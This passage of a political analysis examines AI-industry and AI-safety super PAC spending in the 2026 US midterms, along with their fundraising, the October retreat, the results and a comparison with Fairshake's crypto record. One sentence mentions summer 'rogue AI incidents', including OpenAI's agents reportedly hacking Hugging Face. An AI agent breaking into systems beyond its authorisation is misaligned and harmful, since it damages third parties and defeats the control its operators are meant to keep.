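Leading the Future also had allies, including Innovation Council Action, which pledged about $100 million and also wants one national framework in place of state laws. ABC News' *The AI industry is all in for the 2026 midterms* (2026) linked the group to two of President Trump's advisers. Its reported donors include the Winklevoss twins, who are crypto investors, and people around Elon Musk's company xAI, according to The Next Web. As with Leading the Future's launch pledges, the sum is a poor guide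 to what the group will be able to spend.

Meta concentrated on the states. According to WYSU, it funded super PACs to shape AI policy in Texas and California, and Meta and Google both backed another that works on California legislative races. State legislatures have passed most of the AI laws that the industry objects to, so a company may get more for its money there than in Congress. National totals of AI election spending usually count only federal races, so they omit these committees.

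### Where the two main networks agree

The two networks partly agree on federal preemption, and CNBC found that both also support some safeguards for AI, including protection for children online.

| Issue | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A national framework for AI | Wants one urgently | Wants one with strong safeguards |
| State AI laws | Prefers a single national standard, but supported New York's final RAISE Act | More supportive, and has fought attempts to override them |
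| Federal preemption | A central goal | Acceptable as part of a comprehensive federal law |
| Protecting children online | In favor | In favor |
| Competition with China | Opposes rules that would help China overtake the United States | Wants to keep advanced technology away from China |

In practice, the two sides disagree about what safeguards a federal law must include if it preempts state AI laws. In its February announcement, Anthropic said it expected Public First Action to oppose preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". The other policies it expected the group to support were transparency from the leading developers, export controls on AI chips, and rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. A federal law that required only a little disclosure and canceled stricter state laws might satisfy Leading the Future, but it would not meet Anthropic's condition.

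The two sides may disagree more about who checks the companies. In May, Leading the Future's nonprofit endorsed an Illinois bill but objected to its mandatory outside audits. In July, Anthropic called for independent evaluation of the most powerful models and for governments to have the power to slow or block the release of dangerous ones, though Public First may not share every part of that position. Audits would be harder to agree on than transparency, because a company can comply with a disclosure rule by publishing a document, and an outside auditor could contradict that document.

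### What OpenSecrets counted in June

OpenSecrets is a nonpartisan research group in Washington that was called the Center for Responsive Politics until 2021. It collects the reports that committees file with the FEC, sorts committees and donors by industry, and adds up the amounts, so its totals are only as complete as the filings. A count of super PAC spending on congressional races leaves out pledges, state races and most of what nonprofits spend on issue ads. The count also depends on which committees OpenSecrets classifies as AI-focused.

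In June 2026 OpenSecrets found that AI-focused super PACs had spent $43.3 million on congressional races. Leading the Future's network had spent $23.5 million of that (54%), and Public First's committees had spent $16.6 million (38%). Other groups had spent the remaining amount, about $3.2 million.

These numbers are sometimes dated to July because NPR updated its story on July 14. But the original version, which Michigan Public carried on June 22, already had them. The update raised the amount that AI and tech groups had spent on the Bores race from more than $15 million to more than $29 million and left the national totals alone. The $43.3 million therefore misses at least part of the last surge of spending in New York. Later counts were higher:

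| Date | Source | What it counts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 22 | OpenSecrets | AI-focused super PACs in congressional races | $43.3 million |
| End of June | CNBC | The two main networks | At least $44 million |
| July | Citation Needed | The two main networks | $45.5 million |
| Mid-August | Chenoweth | AI-focused PACs in federal races | $55.5 million |
| Late October | Sledge | The two main networks, primaries only | $50.7 million |

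The August figure comes from *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026), which used Citation Needed's tracker. It is higher than Sledge's October figure because it includes more groups and is not limited to primaries.

NPR used numbers from OpenSecrets but relied on other people for interpretation. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, said Silicon Valley's political money used to come mainly from executives' own donations and corporate PACs. She called the AI groups' more aggressive spending "a real experiment" in whether money could sway races the way the companies wanted.

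### Had the safety groups overtaken Leading the Future?

By October some observers thought the balance had changed. Hashim and Irwin wrote on October 16, a day after the filing deadline, that Leading the Future was "in dire straits" and that the safety PACs had become "a major funding force". They relied on figures of several different kinds:

| Group | Amount | What the figure is |
| --- | --- | --- |
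| Leading the Future | $0 | New donations, third quarter |
| Building the Future | $0 | Donations reported up to September 30 |
| Guardrails Alliance | $1.65 million | New donations in its October filing |
| Tomorrow Together | $4 million | Announced spending |
| Public First | $3 million | Gift to another super PAC, which supports Scott Wiener |

Wiener is a California Democrat who has long worked on AI safety. Only the first three rows cover fundraising. They show that the Guardrails Alliance raised $1.65 million while Leading the Future raised nothing. The comparison leaves out what Public First raised that quarter and the money of both networks' nonprofits. Hashim and Irwin give no fundraising total for either camp.

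Leading the Future had raised far more than rival groups since its launch. AI-focused PACs had raised $107 million by mid-August, Chenoweth reported. Leading the Future's network accounted for about $76 million of that, or roughly 70%, and all the other groups together accounted for about $31 million. The Guardrails Alliance's new donations were much too small to close the gap.

The two sides' fundraising totals are much closer when nonprofits are included, though these figures come from the groups themselves. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, and Anthropic's second gift would take that above $100 million. Leading the Future had announced more than $140 million in April. If that sum included the Brockmans' unpaid $25 million, the real figure was nearer $115 million, and the smaller safety groups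 could have made up most of the difference. This comparison also leaves out Innovation Council Action. If its donors paid its $100 million, the industry's side would again be well ahead.

Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms. The total combines Anthropic's money with that of Leading the Future's donors, so it doesn't show how much each side gave. The center counted Andreessen Horowitz's gifts twice in its May complaint, and if it repeated that mistake here, the total is too high.

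The safety groups are more likely to have caught up in spending. Public First had spent $20.8 million by July. You Can Push Back's $3.3 million and the Guardrails Alliance's $1.2 million against Leading the Future's candidates bring the total to $25.3 million. Tomorrow Together's announced $4 million and Public First's gift to the Wiener group would raise it to $32.3 million. Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million by mid-October. The safety groups' total mixes dates and types of spending, but it is probably too low because it leaves out most of what Public First spent after July.

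Much of the money on both sides has no publicly named donor. Public First Action has not named the sources of more than $60 million of the sum it says it has raised. Carson told CNBC only that its donors included employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X. Leading the Future's filings and the Brockmans' pledge leave a smaller amount, roughly $39 million, of its announced total unexplained. Public First, which was founded to oppose Leading the Future, wants AI companies to be more open about their models but has been less open than that super PAC about its own funding.

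## The retreat of October 2026 and the explanations offered for it

Leading the Future had already done its biggest spending of the midterms by July 2026, when Axios suggested that the biggest AI spending might still lie ahead. By October 26, eight days before the vote, the network had spent $7.4 million on general election races, less than it had spent against Alex Bores in one primary. Most of the $7.4 million went to safe seats. The network still had more than $20 million in the bank.

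### Who reported the slowdown, and on what evidence

Hashim and Irwin described the retreat on October 16 in Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, using reports that committees had filed with the FEC the day before. The network had spent about $4.65 million in the previous month, mostly on uncompetitive races. That included $200,000 for Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin took the Moran spending as a sign that the group had strayed from its mission. It was not a complete break with the network's past, since the network had already backed Democrats who wanted AI regulation, but a bill with that name was far from what its donors had in mind.

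Transformer was not a detached observer, since Hashim had written at the launch that the group meant to "throw obscene amounts of money at politicians to discourage AI regulation". Its reporting had reportedly helped to anger OpenAI's staff about the super PAC. Anyone can check the spending figures in the filings, but the explanations depend more on the writers' judgment.

Sledge's October 29 analysis in The Intercept was more systematic. He compared the AI super PACs' spending in FEC records with independent ratings of the races, and interviewed people who follow campaign finance and the industry. The Intercept often criticizes corporate money in politics, and has been suing OpenAI since 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT. It disclosed the lawsuit. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026) points out that the explanations in the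 article come from outside observers and rivals.

The harshest account, Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026), appeared on October 31. It reported that the super PAC, once touted as a "death star" for anti-AI candidates, was losing donors and spending far less than other tech PACs. An anonymous Democratic bundler from Silicon Valley, who collects other people's donations for candidates, said the group was "trying to hide right now".

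Cedar News credits these few lines to its own editorial team, but they look like the opening of a longer report by a US political outlet, which remains unidentified. The account cites one anonymous source from one party and gives no figures, so it is much weaker evidence than the other two.

### What the 5% figure measures

Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to general election races that independent ratings classed as contested. He also found that 31% of Leading the Future's general election money, about $2.3 million, had gone to races rated competitive by FiftyPlusOne, an election analytics site. He probably used the same site's ratings for the 5% figure, because the two figures are consistent.

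By October 26, when the spending data end, the two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Five percent of the total is about $3 million. Subtracting Leading the Future's $2.3 million leaves roughly $700,000 for Public First, which had spent $1.1 million on the general election.

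Most of the other 95% went to primaries, which received about 86% of all the money. Most of that went to primaries whose outcome was in doubt. Safe general election races received only about 9%.

All of Leading the Future's spending on competitive races went to one candidate, Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. If the site FiftyPlusOne had rated South Carolina safe, the share of the network's spending counted as competitive would have been zero.

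More money reached South Carolina before the vote. Stan reported that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million there in all, and that the network spent about $10 million on the general election. Adding those figures to Sledge's gives an estimate for the whole campaign:

| | By October 26 | Whole campaign (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both networks, primaries | $50.7 million | $50.7 million |
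| Leading the Future, general election | $7.4 million | About $10 million |
| Of which in South Carolina | About $2.3 million | $4.8 million |
| Public First, general election | $1.1 million | At least $1.1 million |
| Contested general election races, share of all spending | 5% | About 9% |

The share would be a little higher if Public First also added money in close races after October 26. Both networks still spent far more on primaries. The change is larger for Leading the Future alone, since nearly half of its general election money, rather than less than a third, went to a competitive race.

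Some of the increase may have come earlier. The increase almost exactly matches the total that Building the Future, the network's newest committee, spent on Graham. Sledge may have left that committee out of his count, and it had already spent $400,000 by October 16. Either way, the estimate for the whole campaign is the same.

### Did voters care about AI as they never did about crypto?

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which opposes corporate election spending, told Sledge that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". He also mentioned fears about jobs and about AI systems people had never asked for. Hashim and Irwin argued that voters "overwhelmingly want AI regulation" and that no amount of PAC money could overcome that.

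If so, the crypto model was a poor one to copy. Most voters in 2024 could ignore crypto, but people can object to a data center's size and power use even if they have no interest in the technology inside.

The polls support part of this argument. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, collected several in the last week of the campaign and found that few voters ranked AI first:

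| October 2026 poll | Question | Result for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York Times/Siena | Most important issue for your vote, in your own words | Under 0.5%, joint 19th (with data centers) |
| New York Times/Siena, battleground states | The same | Under 1%, but above crime, guns and racism |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Most important problem facing the country | 3%, above education |

In the first poll, 22% named the economy. Industry groups cited such numbers to argue that people did not dislike AI enough to change their votes, and that safety groups were preparing to take credit for other people's wins. Brad Carson of Public First answered that politics depends on uniting small groups of voters who feel strongly about an issue.

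Carson's argument is strongest in very close races. A group of under 1% can decide an election only if the margin is smaller than that and those voters would otherwise have stayed home or voted for the other side. Many people who cared most about data centers may already have had a preferred party.

But a "most important issue" question measures only how many people put AI first, and the public was much less divided in its opinion of AI. A majority of voters in NBC's March poll thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The Intercept cited a Gallup poll in which Americans opposed data centers in their own area. On November 3 voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reported. These votes are not a national sample, since measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry, but they suggest very broad opposition in those places.

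Campaigns acted as if AI and data centers could move votes. In almost half of the key battleground races, the Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned them in its "redbox", the public web text that tells friendly super PACs what to say. Tech and AI ranked sixth by spending among Democratic advertising topics, just ahead of crime and public safety. A super PAC backed by Trump attacked Democrats over their links to data centers, so both parties evidently thought such links would hurt an opponent. Crypto's critics had no comparable issue in 2024.

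Public hostility still does not fully explain the retreat, because the network did most of its primary spending after the March poll had shown dislike of AI. The mood may have worsened over the summer, and Hashim and Irwin blame the "rogue AI incidents" of those months, such as OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face.

Public First's spending is harder to reconcile with this explanation. The group campaigned for the rules that voters were said to want, so anger at the AI industry should have encouraged it to spend more. Instead, it cut back even more sharply. After spending $20.8 million by July, it spent nothing on general election races until a few days before October 26. It may have been short of cash for election ads, and both networks may have decided that House primaries were better value than November races. The drop between June and October was therefore probably not all a response to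 public opinion.

### Altman's remark

In early October, Sam Altman told Politico that the AI industry's spending on midterm candidates was clearly not working. He said he understood why people saw AI so negatively and did not think political money would improve their view of it. He said the industry had to solve the problems that worried people, and that many in it did not understand the situation at all. He also distanced himself from the Silicon Valley investors who were paying to block strict rules, including through Leading the Future.

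This was a striking admission from the head of OpenAI, whose president, Brockman, had been one of the super PAC's largest donors. It was also convenient, because the press had reported only days before that Brockman had decided to stop giving, and Altman had good reason to separate the company from the group. He still wanted lighter regulation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reported that Altman thought the technology's benefits justified some harm and that he still differed from Anthropic on regulation.

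Altman judged the money by whether it made people like AI more. That is a fair test of the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, which ran ads about AI policy, but a poor one of the candidate ads, which hardly mentioned AI. A super PAC could leave AI as unpopular as before and still gain allies in Congress, which is roughly what Fairshake did for crypto. Landymore's (2026) criticism was closer to the network's real aim. He wrote on October 24, in *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*, that the money was not buying the political capital its donors had hoped for.

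### Did the network's help become a liability?

Public opinion could have affected the network's spending more directly, by making its support harmful to the candidates who received it. QuitGPT's coalition had been trying to bring this about. Besides the pledge for politicians, QuitGPT ran an online tracker under the question "Did ChatGPT Buy Your Rep?" Democratic campaign staffers had also urged their party to refuse the network's help.

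The best-known number comes from the polling group Data for Progress, which questioned more than 3,000 likely voters across three states, Ohio, Michigan and Iowa. According to Bot Mutiny, about three-quarters said they were less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had done so. The Guardrails Alliance, which was spending against such candidates, commissioned the poll.

The real effect was almost certainly much smaller. Many people tell pollsters they dislike special-interest money, then vote for their usual party. Voters also have to find out about the support. An ad from American Mission or Think Big names the committee that paid for it, but neither name has any obvious connection with AI, so an opponent has to spend money to tell voters where the ad came from.

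In South Carolina, Annie Andrews, the Democrat running against Senator Graham, did draw the connection, calling her "Data Center Darline". The nickname was short enough to repeat in every speech, and it linked Graham to something voters disliked without requiring Andrews to explain what a super PAC was.

If the network's managers feared that their help would backfire, they would have favored safe seats, where an embarrassed candidate still wins, and avoided Democrats in close races, whose supporters were the most hostile to AI money. Their spending fits both predictions. By October 26, the only competitive general election race they had entered was that of Graham, a Republican.

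Graham's race is also the best evidence that the group wasn't hiding. Its network put $4.8 million into the race, one of the most closely watched in the country, much of it through a committee that Hashim and Irwin describe as "pro-data-center". The group's managers seem to have been cautious in most places but willing to take one large risk.

### Did donors withdraw?

Cedar News was right that Leading the Future spent much less than other tech PACs. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) counted $170.5 million in spending by crypto PACs and $79 million by all AI PACs, including those that wanted more regulation.

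The claim that the group was "hemorrhaging donors" is harder to support. The Brockmans had stopped giving and Ron Conway regretted his gift, but Andreessen Horowitz, the largest donor, had paid its full pledge. More donors may have refused to give than the public record shows, and the anonymous bundler could know about them, because a fundraiser may hear private refusals that never appear in a filing.

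Even so, the network had enough money to enter close races, so donors could have affected its decisions only indirectly, through expectations of future donations. A manager who expects no more money might save what one expecting another $25 million could risk on an expensive Senate race. That would explain some caution in October, but the network has published nothing about its reasoning.

### Did the attack on Bores help him?

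In June, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that crypto's methods did not work for AI. Bores had gained support after the super PAC attacked him. Her article appeared the day before Bores lost the primary, so the super PAC's campaign was less of a failure than the article claimed, at least if the aim was to keep him out of Congress.

Her argument about publicity was stronger. From the start, Bores used the attack to present himself as an expert whom the industry feared. Gizmodo reported that when the group called his bill "uninformed", he pointed to his master's degree in computer science and two patents, then asked on X for donations to stop "Trump mega-donors" from writing tech policy. He later told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Axios similarly said that the AI groups' spending in general had made the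 technology more visible to voters.

Sledge suggested that the New York primary might have forced the industry to keep a lower profile. Attack ads are one way to check this, because a group that had learned from Bores might still support friendly candidates but would hesitate to run ads that could make another opponent famous.

The spending figures fit that prediction well. White found that AI PACs spent only $838,000 during the election cycle on attacks against Republicans' opponents. Crypto PACs spent $41.6 million on such attacks. AI PACs spent another $14.5 million on attacks that helped Democrats, but more than half of that went to Leading the Future's campaign against Bores, which helped his Democratic primary opponents.

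Leading the Future also had an obvious target in the fall. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI and on AI systems that improve themselves. A network following Fairshake's 2024 plan would have wanted to make an example of him, as Fairshake did of Sherrod Brown. White's total implies that all the AI PACs together spent less than $1 million against him.

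The Bores race therefore explains the lack of attacks better than it explains the lack of support for candidates in close races, because ads that praise a candidate for creating local jobs do not turn anyone into a symbol of AI regulation. The managers may have avoided running such ads in close races for the reason Andrews's nickname suggests, or because the races were expensive.

### The case that it was not a retreat

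A defender of the network could say that it was still following Fairshake. Most of the races that tech super PACs entered were safe. White counted 171 contests with crypto or AI money in 2026, including primaries, and classed them by competitiveness. She called a general election competitive if the Cook Political Report, a race-rating service, rated it Toss-up or Lean, and a primary competitive if the polls were close.

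| Type of contest | Share of races | Share of money | Average per race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe bets | 61% | 18% | About $420,000 |
| Competitive races | 26% | 72% | About $4.1 million |

The remaining money went mostly to likely winners. White says that in safe races the PACs are buying or rewarding loyalty and "padding their win rate". The crypto PACs spent about $150,000 in each of 26 seats, which looks more like a standard fee for goodwill than a response to local conditions.

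Sledge told The Intercept's podcast that the AI groups might also want only "a few friends in Congress", since a few members can sometimes stop regulation. That plan makes sense for an industry that wants Congress to do nothing, but Leading the Future wanted a federal law to replace state AI laws. Blocking bills in Washington would leave the state laws in force. To pass a federal law, the group needed majorities, and probably 60 votes in the Senate.

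The comparison with crypto also holds for the number of races, but not for how the money was divided among them. Crypto PACs spent about $64 million on the Ohio Senate race, more than a third of everything they spent in 2026. Leading the Future's largest general election effort, in support of Graham, took about 13% of its independent expenditures. It copied Fairshake's inexpensive habit of supporting likely winners, but tried spending heavily on a single race only once, and on a fairly small scale.

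Leading the Future's defenders can also argue that it saved money deliberately, as Fairshake did after 2024. Hashim expected the group and its remaining donors to regroup and return in 2028 with a "much more partisan" plan. Waiting would be reasonable if the group's managers thought 2026 was a bad year for the AI industry to spend on elections and expected a better one. But public opinion had turned against the industry quickly, and they would need some reason to expect it to improve.

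The network's own statements make it less likely that it was deliberately saving money for 2028. Josh Vlasto told CNBC in the summer, in a story that Rep. Lieu's office reprinted, that it was important to set the rules "now and urgently" because AI was still new and spreading fast. He wanted Congress to pass a law before 2028, and money held until then could do little to help.

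## The November results scored against the crypto record

Leading the Future backed three Republicans in competitive House and Senate races in November 2026, and all three lost. Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general election races the same day but later reported a 92% win rate. All six losing candidates were Republicans, in a year when Democrats won both chambers of Congress.

### South Carolina and Leading the Future's other races

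Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, than on any other general election candidate. Two super PACs in the network, American Mission and Building the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting her, but she lost to Annie Andrews, the Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". The network spent about $10 million in total on the general election, and most of the rest went to safe seats.

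Other totals for Graham are lower. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026), a Higher Ground Institute guide, found $3.2 million in FEC records just after the vote. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White 2026) counted nearly $4.1 million, including money from Graham's primary runoff. The $4.8 million total is probably right, because Building the Future reported $2.51 million and Sledge had found about $2.3 million from the rest of the network. If some of the $4.8 million paid for the runoff, Graham's share of the general election money was a little under half.

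In *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, Rouhandeh (2026) reported that Graham had received more than three times as much from pro-AI groups as any other candidate. Rouhandeh saw the money as a sign of an industry "desperate to maintain allies" rather than a reward for championing AI. Building the Future spent only on Graham, so it finished the election without a win.

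The other two losers were Aaron Flint in Montana's 1st District and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina's 1st. American Mission spent $590,428 on Flint, Stan reported. The network's $509,000 for Buckhout went to her primary, which she won. In the fall, the Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her, and she lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis. White therefore listed the race as a mixed result. Excluding Buckhout's race, the network's record in competitive general elections is 0 of 2.

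A more generous count would add Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat. Gage lists his victory separately from the network's wins in safe seats, which suggests his race was competitive. With both Moskowitz and Buckhout included, the network won one race in four.

These numbers are too small to show whether the ads worked. A group that backed three candidates, each with an even chance of winning, would lose all three races one time in eight, and the chance of losing all three was higher for a group that backed three Republicans in 2026.

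Stan also summarizes tallies by Fortune and WIRED. Fortune looked at the closest races on November 4 and found that most Republicans backed by either AI network had lost. WIRED looked at where Leading the Future had spent its money and concluded that the network had not really affected the midterms. The two findings are consistent, because a group that spends mostly in safe seats will have few close races to lose.

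Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative pro-AI group allied with the network, backed Susan Collins in Maine, Mike Rogers in Michigan, Ashley Hinson in Iowa and Roger Marshall in Kansas for the Senate. All four Republicans lost. The group's Kansas ad openly promoted AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it. That made the race a rare test of a pro-AI message, but a very small one, because AI groups spent only $81,000 supporting Marshall.

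### Public First and the other safety groups

The Democrats Public First supported did better than the Republicans. All four Democrats Gage lists won: Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in California. Of the five Republicans she lists, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won.

In Colorado's 8th District, Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, and Rutinel unseated him. Its most striking failure was in Alabama's 2nd District, where it spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques through the Republican primary. The Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures, won even though Republicans had redrawn the district in their favor and the crypto PACs that helped elect him in 2024 had turned against him.

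Tomorrow Together and the Guardrails Alliance concentrated on attacking candidates. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of the Guardrails Alliance's. Both groups opposed Jon Husted in Ohio, so the 11 defeats involved ten candidates. Nine of the ten were Republicans, and Gage warns that the groups' effect is hard to separate from the Democratic wave. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, whose loss is better evidence that the Guardrails Alliance's opposition mattered, though it is only one race.

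Counts of "AI money" that combine the two camps can therefore be misleading. White lists Rutinel's victory as a win for AI super PACs but notes that Leading the Future's side would hardly call it one.

### Data centers on the ballot

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and went against the industry in 40 of them. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Gage.

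The average margin in the votes was 49 points, according to Fortune's *U.S. midterm elections*, or roughly 75% to 25% in a two-way vote. A swing toward Democrats could not produce margins that large without many Republican votes as well.

The results measure opposition to buildings more than opposition to AI models or to Leading the Future's plan for federal preemption. Still, voters in these places could judge the industry's expansion directly, which they could rarely do in the candidate races.

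### Fairshake's 92%

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman gave the newsletter *Crypto In America* a count of 86 wins in 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, made her own count and separated the competitive races from those in which Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favorite:

| Count | Won | Races | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairshake's own count | 86 | 93 | 92% |
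| White, favorites | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| White, competitive races | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| White, both groups added together | 84 | 92 | 91% |

Fairshake's total has one more race and two more wins than White's two groups combined, so Fairshake and White must also have chosen or scored at least one other race differently. One possible reason is that some candidates won a primary with crypto money and then lost in November. A PAC can count such a race as a success or a failure, depending on which election it scores. White's breakdown for all crypto PACs includes four of these candidates who had been favorites.

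The gap between 84 and 86 matters much less than the gap between 92% and 56%. Four-fifths of the races in White's count involved favorites, who would probably have won nearly all of them without help. In the 18 competitive races, coin flips would produce at least 10 wins about 41% of the time.

Fairshake did much better in primaries than in November. It won only one of its four competitive general election races. If White's 18 include those four, it won nine of the other 14, or 64%. Crypto PACs as a whole spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, of which $30.8 million, also 64%, supported the winning side.

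The year was worse measured by money, because about half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent went to the losing side. Its three general election defeats cost $58.6 million. Crypto PACs also spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary, $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford in an Illinois House primary and $2.1 million against Oliver Gilbert in a Florida House primary, and all three won. If Fairshake paid for all of the primary spending, these six races alone account for $73.5 million, or 48% of its total.

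### Sherrod Brown's return in Ohio

Brown, whom Fairshake had helped to defeat in 2024, won the 2026 race for the Ohio Senate seat that JD Vance had left to become vice president. Crypto PACs spent more than $64 million to oppose him and support Husted, the Republican. That was the most the industry had ever spent on one race, and nearly five times what it spent on any other in 2026.

Fairshake supplied most of this money. Its three general election defeats cost a total of $58.6 million, so other crypto PACs must have spent at least $5 million in Ohio.

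In 2024 Fairshake claimed that Brown would be leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts". The 2026 race makes that claim look weaker, because the industry spent about 60% more opposing him in the same state and he won. The comparison is imperfect, since Brown had a different opponent and had softened his tone on crypto. The biggest change was probably the national mood, which favored Republicans in 2024 and Democrats in 2026.

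Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, an important Fairshake ally who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, also lost his seat despite $1.9 million in crypto spending. Fairshake's only victory in a competitive general election was in Nebraska, where it spent $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent challenging Ricketts. Osborn had also spoken well of crypto, so the victory kept an ally on the Senate Banking Committee but did not defeat an opponent of the industry.

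### The three records side by side

Leading the Future has no published win rate that covers both its primaries and the general election. One of the 28 congressional candidates it had backed by July lost in the primary. If the 28 also include Graham, Flint and Buckhout, at most 24 (86%) won seats in Congress, and fewer if others on the list lost in November.

| Measure | Fairshake, 2024 | Fairshake, 2026 | Leading the Future, 2026 |
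| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate | 53 of 58 (91%), all crypto super PACs | 86 of 93 (92%), by its own count | 25 of 26 primaries (96%); at most 24 of 28 seats (86%) |
| Competitive general elections | Won its two most expensive, Ohio and Michigan | Won 1 of 4 | Won 0 of 3, or 1 of 4 with Moskowitz |
| Most expensive race | Brown lost, as it wanted | Brown won | Bores lost, as it wanted |
| Share of money on losing sides | No comparable figure | About half | At least 18% |

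Win rate is a poor guide to a super PAC's power. Fairshake's win rate was nearly the same in 2024 and 2026, even though it won its four most expensive races in 2024 and lost the most expensive race in its history in 2026.

The 2024 rate was probably inflated in the same way. White looked at the candidates endorsed that year by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase. Forecasters had given 82% of them at least a 75% chance of winning, and 32 of the 39 were incumbents. Fairshake's list was different but also included many likely winners.

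Leading the Future appears to have wasted a smaller share of its money than Fairshake did in 2026. It spent about $5.9 million on Graham, Flint and Buckhout and more than $1 million on Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his Illinois primary. Together that is about $6.9 million of its $37.6 million in independent expenditures. But the share is low mostly because the group preferred safe seats, and the $8.15 million it spent opposing Bores counts as successful only because he lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported AI regulation.

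The network's general election record was much closer to Fairshake's. Graham and Flint together received $5.4 million, so if nearly all of that was for November, about half of the network's general election money went to losers too.

The largest difference is that Fairshake defeated a powerful committee chairman in 2024 and could cite that win to every other senator. Leading the Future's only comparable success was against a state legislator in a House primary. In November, it won no competitive race that could serve as a warning to members of Congress.

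### Was it just a bad year for Republicans?

Defenders of both PACs can reasonably argue that their candidates lost because they were Republicans. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Vance blamed the losses on the war with Iran (Quarshie, 2026, *Vance blames GOP midterm loss on Iran war*). Mississippi elected its first Democratic senator in 44 years, so a Republican defeat in South Carolina can be explained without data centers.

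Republicans also lost where AI super PACs had spent nothing for or against them. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists two such House incumbents in competitive seats, Zach Nunn in Iowa and Mike Lawler in New York. Other wealthy backers of Republicans also fared badly. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Elon Musk's pick in Texas lost, as did the billionaire candidate Vivek Ramaswamy.

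The rival AI networks offer a more useful test. If voters were punishing support from the AI industry's anti-regulation wing, Leading the Future's candidates should have done worse than Public First's candidates from the same party. Gage names 13 candidates outside Leading the Future's safe seats:

| Backed by | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
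| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

Party predicts 12 of the 13 results. Knowing which network backed a candidate adds almost nothing, since Republicans lost whether their backers wanted light rules for AI or strict ones. The sample is small, and a few of the results were never in doubt, such as Wiener's in San Francisco. Two of the results also come from the same race, between Moskowitz and Scott Singer, the Republican whom Public First supported. But a Democratic wave would produce this pattern, and it is hard to explain as a verdict on Leading the Future.

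AI may have helped to create the wave, though. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centers helped Democrats win. Rouhandeh reported that Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 on Newsweek's five-point scale, where a higher score means more support for data centers. A voter who opposed data centers therefore had a reason to vote for Democrats in general, regardless of which PAC had bought the ads.

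In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. This is compatible with the October polls, in which almost nobody ranked AI first, because voters can name many major factors but only one top issue. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, point out that even more voters cited government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. They conclude that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear, even though the center favors AI regulation and had reason to claim a larger effect.

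The swing against Republicans doesn't explain all of these results. Stratton, Ford and Gilbert won Democratic primaries despite crypto spending against them, and the swing had no direct effect on those races. Jackson, whom Leading the Future supported, also lost in a Democratic primary. On the ballot measures, voters sided against data centers by margins far larger than any party's advantage.

Fairshake had also made itself more vulnerable to a bad Republican year. Two of its four biggest campaigns in 2024 helped Democrats, but in 2026 the crypto PACs spent no more than about $1 million to help any one Democrat in a general election, according to White. Leading the Future was more balanced over the whole election but spent the most in the general election on a Republican. Both networks had set out to have allies in whichever party won, and their choices in the fall worked against that aim.

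The same argument makes Fairshake's 2024 record somewhat less impressive. If the national mood explains why Brown won in 2026, it probably explains much of why he lost in 2024, when Trump carried Ohio. The crypto industry can't credit its ads for his loss while blaming the national mood for his win. Most likely, the money had a modest effect both times, and Fairshake's reputation came partly from spending heavily on Republicans in a good year for them.

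### How the super PACs described their results

Fairshake relied on its 92% figure and said much less about Ohio than it had in 2024, according to White. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and its co-founder Brad Carson said, "We showed our might." His network's Democrats did well, but four of the five Republicans listed by Gage lost, which was a setback for a group that wants bipartisan support for AI safety.

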